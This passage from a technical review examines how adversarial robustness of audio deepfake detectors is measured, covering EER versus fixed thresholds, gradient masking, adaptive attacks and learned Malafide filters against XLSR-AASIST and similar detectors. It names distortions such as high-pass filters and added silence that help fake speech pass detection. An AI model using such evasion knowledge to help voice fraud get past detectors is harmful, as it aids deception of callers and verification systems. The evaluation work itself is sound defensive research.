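In four of the six cases, the detector at threshold 0 makes one kind of error 84.1% of the time, but the EER ranges from 2.3% to 84.1%. The fifth row helps explain some extreme published results. When Kawa and colleagues attacked both real and fake recordings, the EER of SpecRNet, a small detector, reached 99%.

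The rise in EER is also a poor measure of how far an attack moved the scores. Raising the fakes' scores by 1 increases the EER of the detector in the example from 2.3% to 6.7%, or 4.4 points. If the original means had been 1 and −1, the same shift would have increased it from 15.9% to 30.9%, or 15 points. An attack can therefore appear more damaging on In-the-Wild than on ASVspoof 2019 LA only because the clean error is higher on In-the-Wild.

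### Keeping the threshold or recomputing it

The two kinds of threshold can give very different error rates even without an attacker. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, fixed the threshold of the published XLSR-AASIST detector on ASVspoof 2019 LA, where the detector's EER was 0.21%. On In-the-Wild, its EER was 11.2%, but at the fixed threshold it rejected 78.7% of real speech and accepted 0.3% of the fakes.

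They also proved that a strictly increasing transformation of the scores cannot change the EER. If $g$ is such a function, the recordings with $g(s(x))\ge t$ are the same ones the original score accepts at some other threshold, so the possible pairs of error rates stay the same. This is why the last attack in the table leaves the EER at 2.3% while most fakes get through.

*Exploring Active Data Selection Strategies for Continuous Training in Deepfake Detection* (2025), a study of image detectors, chose the EER to measure how well a detector separates the classes, regardless of how well its threshold was set. This makes sense for comparing detectors whose scores have different scales. Under attack, however, recomputing the threshold amounts to assuming that the defender has labelled examples of the attacked speech and uses them to reset the detector.

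A defender without labels may be unable to do this. Zhou and Wang tried seven corrections, and the best one on In-the-Wild reduced the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4% by treating the highest-scoring quarter of the recordings as real and the lowest-scoring quarter as fake. The same method made the detector accept every recording in a sample of ASVspoof 2021 DF, where 96% of the recordings were fake.

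The false acceptance rate at a fixed threshold is closer to what a fraudster cares about, but it can also mislead, because a detector that rejects nearly all audio has a low rate under almost any attack. Zhou and Wang recommend reporting both the false acceptance and false rejection rates at a transferred threshold alongside the EER. Doing the same for attacks would make the results easier to interpret.

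### The direction of the error

An attack that raises the scores of fakes can produce the same EER as one that lowers the scores of real speech, as the second and fourth rows of the table show. The first lets fraud through, while the second locks out genuine callers or casts doubt on authentic recordings.

*When Voices Deceive* (Schäfer and Ludwig, 2025) used several measures for this reason. Malafide filters led two small detectors, LCNN and SpecRNet, to accept fakes as real, but they led RawNet3 and a detector combining wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST to flag real speech as fake while still catching the fakes. At a fixed threshold, false rejections can rise only if the attacker also alters real speech, so a test that filters only fakes would miss this failure.

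In tests by Panariello and colleagues, some attack filters learned against one detector lowered another detector's equal error rate (EER). Applying 1,025-weight filters learned against AASIST to the fakes reduced the EER of a detector with a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 encoder from 1.01% to 0.15%. Filters of the same length learned against the wav2vec 2.0 detector reduced AASIST's EER from 0.71% to 0.04%. The detectors probably treated the distortion from an unfamiliar filter as a sign of spoofing, which made the fakes easier to catch. If so, real speech with the same distortion might have caused false alarms.

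### Success rates and pools of attacks

Many papers report an attack success rate, the share of attacked fakes that the detector accepts. This is a false acceptance rate at a fixed threshold, but the threshold varies between papers. Panariello and colleagues, who used the success rate to choose among filters, counted a success when the detector gave the bona fide class a probability above 0.5. For a detector with two outputs, that means a positive difference $z_b-z_s$ between the bona fide and spoof outputs. Zhou and Wang's threshold from ASVspoof 2019 LA was a difference of 4.97, which corresponds to a probability of 0.993. A fake with a bona fide probability of 0.9 would therefore count as a success only under Panariello and colleagues' threshold.

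The denominator also varies. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that some papers count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. In the worked example, this choice lowers the success rate only from 84.1% to 83.8%, but it matters more when the clean error is high.

A real attacker can also try several attacks and keep whichever works. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend finding the worst result for each input and only then averaging. With $N$ recordings and a pool of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, the robust accuracy is

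$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the prediction for } a(x_i) \text{ is correct}\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a recording counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If two attacks each make the model misclassify half of the recordings, robust accuracy could be anything from 50% (when the halves are the same) to 0% (when they don't overlap).

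Mousavi and colleagues used this measure for speech classifiers other than deepfake detectors. The table gives the percentage of recordings that their defended version of the large wav2vec 2.0 still classified correctly.

| Attack at 30 dB | Keywords | Spoken commands | Speakers | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with automatic step size | 69.5 | 73.1 | 40.5 | 34.7 |
| Attack on the classifier's margin | 68.4 | 68.3 | 42.2 | 32.1 |
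| Attack on the encoder's features | 76.7 | 84.6 | 51.8 | 44.3 |
| Attack shaped by human hearing | 79.5 | 86.3 | 53.0 | 45.8 |
| Correct under all four | 67.4 | 66.7 | 37.7 | 29.6 |

Combining the attacks lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.8 points compared with the strongest single attack. Using only a weaker attack would have changed the measured accuracy more. For spoken commands, accuracy was 86.3% under the attack shaped by human hearing, almost 20 points higher than under the combined attacks.

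The EER has no direct equivalent, because a detector's decision on a recording is right or wrong only relative to a threshold. An evaluator could instead take each fake's highest score across all attacks and compute one EER from those scores. Alavi averaged the EERs for two filter lengths, 257 and 1,025 weights, which understates what an attacker could achieve by choosing the better filter.

### Attacks that are too weak

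Raising a fake's score can never lower the EER. When the attacker alters only fakes, the EER measured under an attack is therefore a lower bound on the EER under the best attack within the same budget. The latter may be much higher. In *MixedTruth* (2026), PGD with 20 steps and changes capped at 0.002 per sample made the detector Nes2Net-X misclassify 61.73% of synthetic inputs as real. AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, raised this to 87.03% with the same cap.

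Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack after many published defences had proved much weaker than their designers believed. It combines two versions of PGD with two other attacks, one of which needs no gradients. The PGD versions start with large steps. When progress stalls, they halve the step size and continue from the best point so far. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 image classifiers, and for all but one they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported. For 13 of them, the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

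An attack run for too few steps can understate the error rate. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack's success rate stays the same. Mousavi and colleagues made a similar check and found that accuracy stopped falling after 50 steps and two random starts. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. In Croce and Hein's experiments, ordinary PGD with a fixed step size often levelled off at a lower loss than their version reached, even after 1,000 steps.

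Testing with a single weak attack can make a detector look much more robust than it is. In experiments by Kawa and colleagues, RawNet3 had an EER of about 21% under one-step FGSM, between 31% and 55% under ten-step PGD, and between 74% and 85% under FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack. The average distortion of the successful examples was similar for all three attacks. Kawa and colleagues called RawNet3 the most robust of their three detectors, but it had the highest EER of the three under FAB.

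**Masked gradients.** The cross-entropy gradient shrinks when the detector is confident and correct, which is one cause of gradient masking. For a fake with score $s=z_b-z_s$, it contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

For $s=-2$, the factor is 0.12. Multiplying both outputs of the detector by ten changes no decision at threshold 0 and leaves the clean EER unchanged, but $s$ becomes −20 and the factor drops to $2\times10^{-9}$. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on an image classifier whose gradient was zero in almost every entry. Dividing the classifier's outputs by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing any prediction on unaltered images.

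For a detector with two outputs, the attacker can avoid the problem by maximising $z_b-z_s$ directly. Croce and Hein's own remedy, a ratio of differences between outputs, needs at least three classes, so it does not work here without modification.

A defence's design can also mask gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes: a processing step without a usable derivative, randomness during testing, and a chain of computations so long that gradients vanish or explode. Attackers can get around each one. For example, if a defence first cleans up the input, the attacker can run that step normally but treat it as changing nothing when computing the gradient. Of nine defences at a leading 2018 conference, seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly.

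Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds successful perturbations where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on its budget does not always succeed.

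None of these signs proves masking, since a badly tuned attack can produce them too. When Kawa and colleagues doubled the cap per sample, SpecRNet's EER under FGSM fell from 96.8% to 87.2%. A larger cap cannot weaken the best possible perturbation, because it still allows everything the smaller cap did. But FGSM always moves each sample by the full cap, so it may overshoot. The first sign appeared in tests of Sabre, a defence for image classifiers, where 100 steps of PGD did less damage than one step of FGSM. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traced Sabre's apparent robustness to a bug, and correcting one line of code broke the defence.

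An adaptive attack is designed around how a particular defence works. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without one to be of very limited use, because standard attacks and their settings were developed against other models. A defence that withstands one adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke thirteen defences, most of which their authors had tried to test adaptively, by finding each one's weak point and designing a new loss function around it.

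*Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* proposes a defence that trains on perturbations between 4 and 8 kHz, so the paper's adaptive attack puts the whole perturbation below 4 kHz. Against a baseline detector without the defence, standard PGD raised the EER from 1.19% to 11.42%, while the adaptive attack raised it to 22.10%. This gap is odd because the baseline has no special protection at high frequencies for an attack to avoid. If both attacks had the same budget, standard PGD could have chosen the same low-frequency perturbations. In that case it missed much stronger perturbations within its budget, and 11.42% is a poor measure of the baseline's robustness.

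### Three checks on a learned filter

Alavi's study of Malafide attacks on XLSR-AASIST checks for several of these problems. It compares detectors trained on randomly filtered speech with detectors trained on worst-case filters, which the training procedure keeps adjusting to fool them. Under attack, the EER on In-the-Wild averaged 36.7% for the detectors trained with random filters and 28.7% for those trained with worst-case filters.

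The standard attack ran for 1,500 steps. On two training seeds, extending it to 4,500 steps raised the EER from 32.3% to 36.1% for worst-case training and from 38.8% to 41.8% for random filters. So the attack had not converged at 1,500 steps, and it may not have converged at 4,500 either. The gap between the two groups changed less than the EERs did, narrowing from 6.5 to 5.7 points.

Alavi checked for masked gradients by learning filters against a standard detector and applying them unchanged to the filter-trained ones. On ASVspoof 2019 LA, these transferred filters were weaker than direct attacks for all twelve training configurations, by 0.6 to 4.6 points of EER on average. If they had been stronger, it would have shown that the direct attacks were failing to find the most damaging filters. Their weakness is some evidence against masking but doesn't rule it out, because a transferred filter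 can also be weak when the two detectors rely on different features of the sound. A gradient-free search over filter weights would test for masking more directly.

The third check tested whether the detectors were rejecting all filtered audio, which could give a low attacked EER because Malafide alters only fakes. Alavi passed the real speech through the attack filter too. If the detectors had been rejecting filtered audio, the scores of real speech would have dropped and the EER would have risen. Instead, the EER fell to 24.7% for worst-case training and 25.5% for random filters, which suggests that the filters also raised the scores of real speech.

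When real and fake speech had passed through the same filter, the 8-point advantage of worst-case training shrank to less than one point. Worst-case training therefore seems to help by limiting how far a filter can raise a fake's score relative to unfiltered real speech. Filtering had the opposite effect on real speech from the one Schäfer and Ludwig found for their detector with wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST, possibly because all of the detectors in Alavi's check had trained on filtered speech from both classes and so had learned that a filtered recording can be real.

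## How detectors with self-supervised encoders perform under attack

Detectors with self-supervised encoders make many more errors when an attacker can use their gradients. A single learned filter can raise the EER of XLSR-AASIST from under 1% to 14% on its in-domain benchmark, and from 11% to 37% on recordings from the internet. Some studies have found that these detectors are still harder to fool than smaller ones, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

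### A learned filter against XLSR-AASIST

Alavi trained five copies of the standard XLSR-AASIST detector on ASVspoof 2019 LA, changing only the seed that sets the random choices in training, then used Malafide filters learned against each copy as the attack. Training followed the usual recipe, but with 10 passes through the data instead of 100 and a learning rate ten times as high. It included RawBoost, a standard method of randomly distorting training audio, partly with filters.

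On 2019 LA, Alavi learned each attack filter from 4,000 fakes and computed the EER from 10,000 other fakes and all 7,355 real recordings. In a smaller study with three seeds, Alavi also attacked the detector on part of the ASVspoof 5 development data, using fakes from systems A13 to A16.

| Test data | Clean EER | EER under Malafide | Implied rise in the fakes' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | 0.5% | 14.0% | 3.0 |
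| In-the-Wild | 11.0% | 37.2% | 1.8 |
| ASVspoof 5 development (A13–A16) | 10.5% | 47.4% | 2.4 |

The last column is an estimate based on the normal model from the worked example, where real and fake scores have the same standard deviation. If an attack raises the scores of all fakes equally and leaves real speech alone, the rise in standard deviations is

$$2\left[\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{EER}_{\text{attacked}})-\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{EER}_{\text{clean}})\right].$$

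Real scores won't fit this model exactly, but it helps compare the rows. The attack raised EER by 26 points on In-the-Wild and 13.5 on 2019 LA, yet the model implies that scores rose less on In-the-Wild. EER probably rose more there because the clean error was already higher, not because the filter was more effective.

If the threshold stays where it was set on clean audio, the same model predicts that the detector would accept about 66% of the attacked fakes on 2019 LA and 72% on In-the-Wild.

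On the ASVspoof 5 recordings, a non-linear filter similar to Malacopula raised the EER to 57.2%, so the detector tended to rate the attacked fakes as more genuine than real speech. The ASVspoof 5 figures depend heavily on which checkpoint of the detector Alavi tested. Those given here are for the checkpoint that did best on ASVspoof 2019 development data, which is the usual way to choose one.

Alavi did not limit the strength of the attack filters and did not report testing whether the filtered voices still sounded natural or fooled a speaker verification system. The results therefore apply to an attacker who only needs to get past the detector.

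### FGSM and PGD

There is less evidence on added noise. Schäfer and Ludwig attacked four detectors with FGSM and with PGD under a limit on $\|\delta\|_2$, using each detector's own gradients. Both attacks worked against all four, including the one combining wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, but did the most harm to the two small detectors, LCNN and SpecRNet. RawNet3 was also less affected than those two, although it has no self-supervised encoder, so pretraining cannot fully explain the difference.

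*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) is the largest benchmark of such attacks, but it appears to include no detector with a self-supervised encoder. It tests twelve detectors on five datasets. Six classify spectrograms, and several of these come from research on manipulated images of faces. The other six work on the raw waveform. Uddin and colleagues leave detectors based on foundation models (large pretrained networks) to future work.

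Their results do show that other detectors can fail badly. On ASVspoof 2019, the mean EER of the six waveform detectors rose from 10% on clean audio to 40% under FGSM and 80% under PGD. Over all five datasets, the figures were 30%, 62% and 87%. The budgets were large, though, with PGD caps ranging from 0.003 to 0.06 per sample. If the attack uses the whole budget, speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.05 has an SNR between 24 dB and −2 dB. At −2 dB, the noise is stronger than the speech.

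The results for the spectrogram detectors are harder to trust. For one of them, ABC-CapsNet, the paper reports an EER of 24% and an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.51 under PGD on ASVspoof 2019. The AUC is the probability that a random real recording scores higher than a random fake. At an EER of 24%, 76% of real recordings score above the threshold and 76% of fakes score below it. At least 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%, of pairs of one real and one fake recording are therefore in the right order, so the AUC cannot be below 0.58. Several other entries for these detectors have the same problem.

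Other studies of PGD also tested only detectors without a pretrained speech encoder. Kayhan and Yan attacked AASIST, RawGAT-ST and Res-TSSDNet, a residual network that also works directly on the waveform. Kawa and colleagues attacked LCNN, SpecRNet and RawNet3. Evidence from other speech tasks suggests that pretrained encoders are vulnerable too. Even after Mousavi and colleagues added a defence to the large wav2vec 2.0, PGD at 30 dB made it misclassify about 30% of spoken keywords.

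### Are large encoders harder to fool?

Panariello and colleagues compared a detector that has a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 encoder with AASIST and RawNet2, which don't have such an encoder. They trained Malafide filters of seven lengths to attack each detector on ASVspoof 2019 LA. The table gives the EER in percent, with results for a transfer attack in the last column.

| Filter weights | RawNet2, own filters | AASIST, own filters | wav2vec 2.0, own filters | wav2vec 2.0, filters from AASIST |
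|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 65 | 15.6 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| 129 | 20.7 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| 257 | 21.5 | 9.7 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| 513 | 22.0 | 13.9 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| 1,025 | 21.9 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 0.2 |
| 2,049 | 16.2 | 9.4 | 10.9 | 0.3 |
| 4,097 | 11.9 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 1.8 |

Panariello and colleagues concluded that the wav2vec 2.0 detector was the most robust of the three, because its highest EER under its own filters was 12.3%, compared with 13.9% for AASIST and 22.0% for RawNet2. Schäfer and Ludwig's FGSM and PGD results are consistent with this, since the attacks degraded the small detectors most.

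The large encoder had a clearer advantage in a further test by Panariello and colleagues. They combined each detector with a speaker verification system, so that a fake had to pass as real speech and sound like the right person. Filters with 257 weights raised the combined system's EER from 1.2% to 11.2% with AASIST, but only from 1.5% to 1.6% with the wav2vec 2.0 detector. Their explanation is that a more complex detector takes more distortion to fool, and that this distortion also spoils the imitation of the voice. This is plausible, but 257 weights was also the length at which the filters did the least damage to the wav2vec 2.0 detector on its own, so stronger filters for this detector might have changed the result.

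The same table can be used to argue the opposite, that the wav2vec 2.0 detector only looks robust because the attacks were weak. Its EER was higher than AASIST's at four of the seven filter lengths, and the mean over all seven is 9.4% for both. It leads overall only when the comparison is limited to each detector's highest EER, and those two values differ by less than two percentage points.

The results also suggest that stronger filters exist than the ones the attacks used. A filter with 513 weights can do everything that one with 129 can, since the attacker can set the extra weights to zero. Yet the EER of the wav2vec 2.0 detector fell from 9.5% at 129 weights to 7.0% at 513, a drop more likely due to the search for the filter than to the detector. A similar problem appeared with RawNet2, whose EER reached 23.9% under filters learned against AASIST, higher than under any filter learned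 against RawNet2 itself.

Differences in clean accuracy also complicate the ranking. Under the normal model, the most damaging filters raised the fakes' scores by about 2.1 standard deviations for RawNet2, 2.3 for the wav2vec 2.0 detector and 2.7 for AASIST. RawNet2 had by far the highest attacked EER but the smallest shift. A wider margin on clean audio is useful to a defender, but it doesn't show that the encoder's response to a filter is more stable.

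Large encoders look most robust under transfer attacks. The wav2vec 2.0 detector's EER was at most 3.6% under filters learned against AASIST and 1.8% under filters learned against RawNet2. But neither substitute model contained a pretrained encoder, and a well-informed attacker would choose one that did. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that weak transfer attacks can make singing-voice deepfake detectors with self-supervised encoders seem more robust than they are.

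Alavi's results show that a transfer attack can be almost as strong as a direct one when the substitute closely resembles the target. On 2019 LA, filters learned against the standard XLSR-AASIST raised the EER of a version trained on mildly filtered speech from 0.9% to 7.0%, while filters learned directly against that version raised it to 7.8%. The two detectors shared an encoder, a detection head, a training corpus and a seed, so this is close to the best case for an attacker without access to the target.

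The ranking of detectors can also change with the attack. Schäfer and Ludwig found that Malafide's filter length affected their wav2vec 2.0 detector more than RawNet3, and that results were worst on heavily degraded recordings. In Kawa and colleagues' tests, the detector that looked most robust under FGSM and PGD had the highest EER under a stronger attack. A ranking from one attack is therefore weak evidence that one type of detector is more robust than another.

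Detectors with large pretrained encoders probably do better than the smallest detectors against the attacks in these studies. There is little evidence that they do better than AASIST when the attacker has full access. Their resistance to filters from unrelated detectors is weak evidence that they would resist an attacker who uses the same public encoder. Alavi's study used the more thorough attacks but tested only one type of detector, so its results cannot be used to compare types.

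### Ordinary distortion

Many robustness tests use distortions that are not optimised against the detector, such as background noise, compression or a change of speed. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detectors* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2025) tested ten detectors on 16 such distortions. It focused on distortions that left the audio at acceptable quality, according to a model of human hearing. Five of the detectors were conventional, including LCNN, RawNet2 and AASIST, and the other five used the foundation models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, Wav2Vec2-BERT, Whisper and CLAP. All ten were nearly perfect on clean recordings from WaveFake, a dataset of speech from six vocoders.

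Most detectors were robust to noise but less robust to compression, especially by neural codecs. Detectors with foundation models generally did better than the others, and larger versions of Whisper did better than smaller ones, with diminishing returns. Li and colleagues attribute the foundation models' advantage to self-supervised learning and large-scale pretraining. Scale is the safer explanation, because Whisper and CLAP are not self-supervised in the sense used here. Whisper was trained on transcribed speech, and CLAP on audio paired with text.

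The advantage of foundation models had clear exceptions. Pitch shifting or time stretching caused severe errors even in detectors that use them, although the sound quality remained good. Removing low frequencies hurt the detectors with wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, while AASIST did well whether low or high frequencies were removed.

*From Scores to Evidence* (2026) includes a similar test of three detectors with frozen encoders in 24 settings, four each for noise, low-pass filters, high-pass filters, speed, resampling and quantisation (rounding the samples more coarsely). The table gives the EER in percent.

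| Frozen encoder | Mean of 24 settings | Noise at 15 dB | Noise at 0 dB | Only frequencies above 2.5 kHz | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Large | 12.8 | 12.7 | 31.2 | 20.1 | 31.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 13.4 | 12.9 | 36.0 | 25.1 | 36.0 |
| WavLM Large | 14.8 | 11.3 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

WavLM has the lowest EER of the three in 19 of the 24 settings, but the highest mean EER because it fails badly in a few. Its worst result is an EER of 71%, when a filter removes most of the sound below 2.5 kHz. WavLM might be a reasonable choice for ordinary recordings, but an attacker would use that filter, and could find it by trying 24 simple settings, without any gradients.

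In *DeePen*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) attacked six public detectors and several commercial ones without access to their internals. They applied 17 simple changes, with random settings, to real and fake recordings. A detector with wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST was among the stronger public ones, but every system had at least one weakness. High-pass filters and added silence helped fakes pass as real, while background music and time stretching made real speech look fake. Background music reduced the accuracy of one of the better commercial systems from 99% to about 78%.

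*DeePen* and the paper on frozen encoders both call their changes to the audio "attacks", but both run distortion tests, which measure the detector's error on a fixed set of changes, often as an average. An adversarial attack such as PGD instead searches for the most harmful change.

Even a very large set of distortions can miss the harmful ones, for the same reason that random noise does far less damage than FGSM noise of the same size. A small random change to a filter typically shifts the score less than the most effective change of that size, by a factor equal to the square root of the number of adjustable weights. With 1,024 weights, the random change shifts the score only 1/32 as far. A detector could therefore withstand thousands of random filters and still fail against a learned one. For example, XLSR-AASIST's standard training already includes random filters, but Malafide's learned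 filters still raised its EER to 37.2% on In-the-Wild.

In Uddin and colleagues' benchmark, random noise raised the mean EER of the six waveform detectors on ASVspoof 2019 from 10% to 22%, while PGD raised it to 80%. The two perturbations were roughly similar in size, with standard deviations from 0.001 to 0.05 for the noise and caps from 0.003 to 0.06 for PGD. Most of the damage from PGD must therefore have come from the direction of its perturbation.

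A detector that fails on a plain high-pass filter will also fail against an attacker who is free to use one. Good results on distortion tests only show that the detector can handle the distortions tested.

### A gap that looks like an attack

ASVspoof 5 contains adversarial filters in its evaluation data but not in its development data, so the attacks may explain the difference in error between the two. In *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026) froze XLS-R and trained a small classifier on the outputs of four of its 24 layers, using only ASVspoof 2019 LA. Over three seeds, the mean EER was 0.86% on the development part of ASVspoof 5 and 11.03% on the evaluation part. They concluded that the gap is "driven by adversarial attacks rather than domain shift", arguing that the two parts share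 the same data and attack algorithms.

Wang and colleagues built the two parts with different spoofing systems and different speakers. They also applied various lossy codecs to the evaluation data, including the real speech, to imitate transmission and compression. The adversarial filters are therefore only one of at least four differences between the parts.

A rough calculation shows how much the filters would have to do to explain the gap alone. Seven of the sixteen evaluation systems use them. Suppose that each system supplied the same number of fakes, and that the detector accepted 0.86% of the unfiltered ones, as in the development data. To reach 11.03% overall, it would have to accept

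$$\frac{11.03-\tfrac{9}{16}\times0.86}{7/16}\approx24\%$$

of the filtered fakes. Four of the seven systems use Malafide filters learned against AASIST, and in Panariello and colleagues' experiments such filters never raised the EER of a wav2vec 2.0 detector above 3.6%. That was a different detector and corpus, and the other three systems use only Malacopula, so 24% isn't impossible. But it would be a much stronger transfer than they measured.

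The other differences could easily produce an EER of this size. Alavi's standard XLSR-AASIST, also trained only on ASVspoof 2019 LA, had a clean EER of 10.5% on systems A13 to A16, which use no adversarial filters. EER can also vary widely between systems within the development data. In *From Scores to Evidence*, a simple method that compared each recording with its nearest neighbours among HuBERT features had an EER of 1.9% on A14 and 29.3% on A15, with the same real recordings. Codecs may also add to the error, because compression badly affected detectors in Li and colleagues' tests.

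Beheshti and colleagues' choice of layers makes the gap more puzzling, if anything. They ranked the layers by accuracy on six test sets, including the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data. This should have slightly lowered the EER on the evaluation part, but it was still almost 13 times as high.

The 11.03% is therefore a valid measure of performance on a difficult and varied test set, but it is not an EER under adversarial attack, and the 10-point gap does not measure the effect of adversarial perturbation. An easy first check would be to compute separate EERs for the nine unfiltered and the seven filtered systems. If the error stayed near 11% on the unfiltered systems, the filters could not be the main cause of the gap. A cleaner test would be to run the same fakes through the same codecs with and without the adversarial filter. This could start with A20 and A23 in the database, which are filtered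 versions of the development systems A12 and A09.

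## Why a small change in the audio can move the encoder's output

A detection head receives only the encoder's features, so a change in the audio can affect the result only if it changes those features. For a frozen encoder with a linear head, whether an attack can succeed depends on how far the perturbation shifts the features (the movement) and how far the original features lie from the head's decision boundary (the margin). A fragile detector may have large movements, small margins or both.

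### Movement and margin

Let $z(x)$ be the feature vector that the head receives for a recording $x$. A perturbation $\delta$ moves it by

$$r=z(x+\delta)-z(x).$$

A linear head computes the score $s(x)=w^\top z(x)+b$ and accepts the recording if $s(x)\ge t$. The boundary consists of all feature vectors that score exactly $t$, and its distance from $z(x)$ is

$$m(x)=\frac{|s(x)-t|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The attack changes the score by $w^\top r$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

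$$|s(x+\delta)-s(x)|=|w^\top r|\le\|w\|_2\,\|r\|_2.$$

If $\|r\|_2<m(x)$, the score changes by less than $|s(x)-t|$, so it cannot reach the threshold and the decision stays the same. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to each competing class, and the nearest boundary determines the margin.

For example, a head with two features, weights $w=(3,4)$, $b=0$ and a threshold of 0 gives a fake with features $(-2,-1)$ a score of −10. The length of $w$ is 5, so the fake's margin is $10/5=2$.

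| Movement | Length | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1.2) | 1.5 | −2.5 | Spoof |
| (1.5, 2.0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | Bona fide |
| (4, −3) | 5.0 | −10 | Spoof |

The movement $(4,-3)$ is two and a half times as long as the margin, but it runs parallel to the boundary and leaves the score unchanged. A movement shorter than the margin is therefore not necessary for keeping the same decision, though it is sufficient.

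*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proved an earlier version of this result and tested it on images. In one experiment, a linear head on a frozen encoder classified 42.2% of images correctly under attack, but only 13.4% of images met the condition. All of those were robust, so about two thirds of the robust images did not meet it. The guarantee is also hard to apply in practice, because it requires the largest movement possible within the budget, and an experiment measures only the largest one that an attack found.

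The last layer of XLSR-AASIST is linear, so the condition applies exactly to the 160-dimensional embedding that this layer receives. It does not apply directly to the output of XLS-R, because the graph layers between XLS-R and the embedding can enlarge or shrink a change in that output.

### How far attacks move the features

A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the encoder's output by $r\approx J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ holds the derivative of every feature with respect to every audio sample. $J$ amplifies perturbations in some directions far more than in others. An attacker can use gradients to find those directions, while random noise usually has only a small component along them. The pretraining tasks of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM do not penalise this amplification. WavLM's training adds noise and second speakers to the audio, but these sounds are not chosen to change the output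 as much as possible.

*Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compared optimised noise with random noise of about the same strength. The attack optimised the noise to move the encoder's features as far as possible, using no information about the head or the task. The table gives the results for speech recognition with a frozen wav2vec 2.0.

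| Perturbation | Movement relative to the length of the original features | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised on wav2vec 2.0 | 81% | 19.2% |
| Optimised on HuBERT | 58% | 5.5% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 30% | 0.5% |

The noise optimised on wav2vec 2.0 moved the features 2.7 times as far as random noise did, but caused 40 times as many word errors. This would make sense if most margins were larger than the movement from random noise but smaller than the movement from the optimised noise. The two kinds of noise may also have moved the features in different directions.

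Shifts of similar size in the encoder's output can affect a deepfake detector very differently. In *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking*, Yong, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) added an inaudible watermark at about 39 dB that was not optimised to fool a detector. In a detector with XLS-R, the watermark moved the embeddings of fakes by an average of 22.1 on ASVspoof 2021 LA and 21.6 on In-the-Wild. Yet the EER rose from 2.9% to 29.3% on 2021 LA and only from 7.5% to 8.1% on In-the-Wild. One possible reason is that the embeddings of real speech moved as far as those of fakes on In-the-Wild, but only half as far on 2021 LA.

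However, the rise on 2021 LA may reflect a problem with the watermarked files. All seven detectors in the study had similar EERs on those files, between 29.3% and 30.8%, although their EERs on clean audio ranged from 2.2% to 11.5% and only some had a pretrained encoder.

### Stabilising the encoder

Mousavi and colleagues based their defence on movement and margin. They tested frozen large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM on recognising keywords, spoken commands, speakers and emotions. For each task, they averaged every layer's features over time, mixed the layers using trained weights, and trained a linear classifier on the mixture. Robust accuracy is the share of recordings that the classifier got right under all four attacks at 30 dB. Two of the attacks were adaptive, one designed to shrink the margin and the other to increase the movement.

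Without a defence, the attacks reduced wav2vec 2.0's keyword accuracy from 95.2% to 5.5%. The highest accuracy under attack across the 12 encoder-task pairs was 7.5%, for WavLM on keywords. WavLM's training on noisy mixtures therefore gave it little protection against optimised noise.

The first stage of the defence retrains the encoder on 100 hours of unlabelled speech, before anyone has chosen a task. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the perturbation that most changes the layers' outputs, with extra weight on the layer whose output changes most, and training reduces that change. A penalty keeps the features of unaltered speech close to those the original encoder produces. Mousavi and colleagues then froze the retrained encoder and trained the layer weights and classifier on clean recordings. In the second stage, they adjusted only the classifier to enlarge its margins, again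 without attacked recordings.

The table gives clean and robust accuracy in percent for wav2vec 2.0.

| Defence | Keywords | Spoken commands | Speakers | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 / 5.5 | 94.1 / 2.7 | 87.6 / 0.5 | 67.5 / 0.8 |
| Last layer stabilised | 92.5 / 38.2 | 91.2 / 36.1 | 84.1 / 15.6 | 64.8 / 9.8 |
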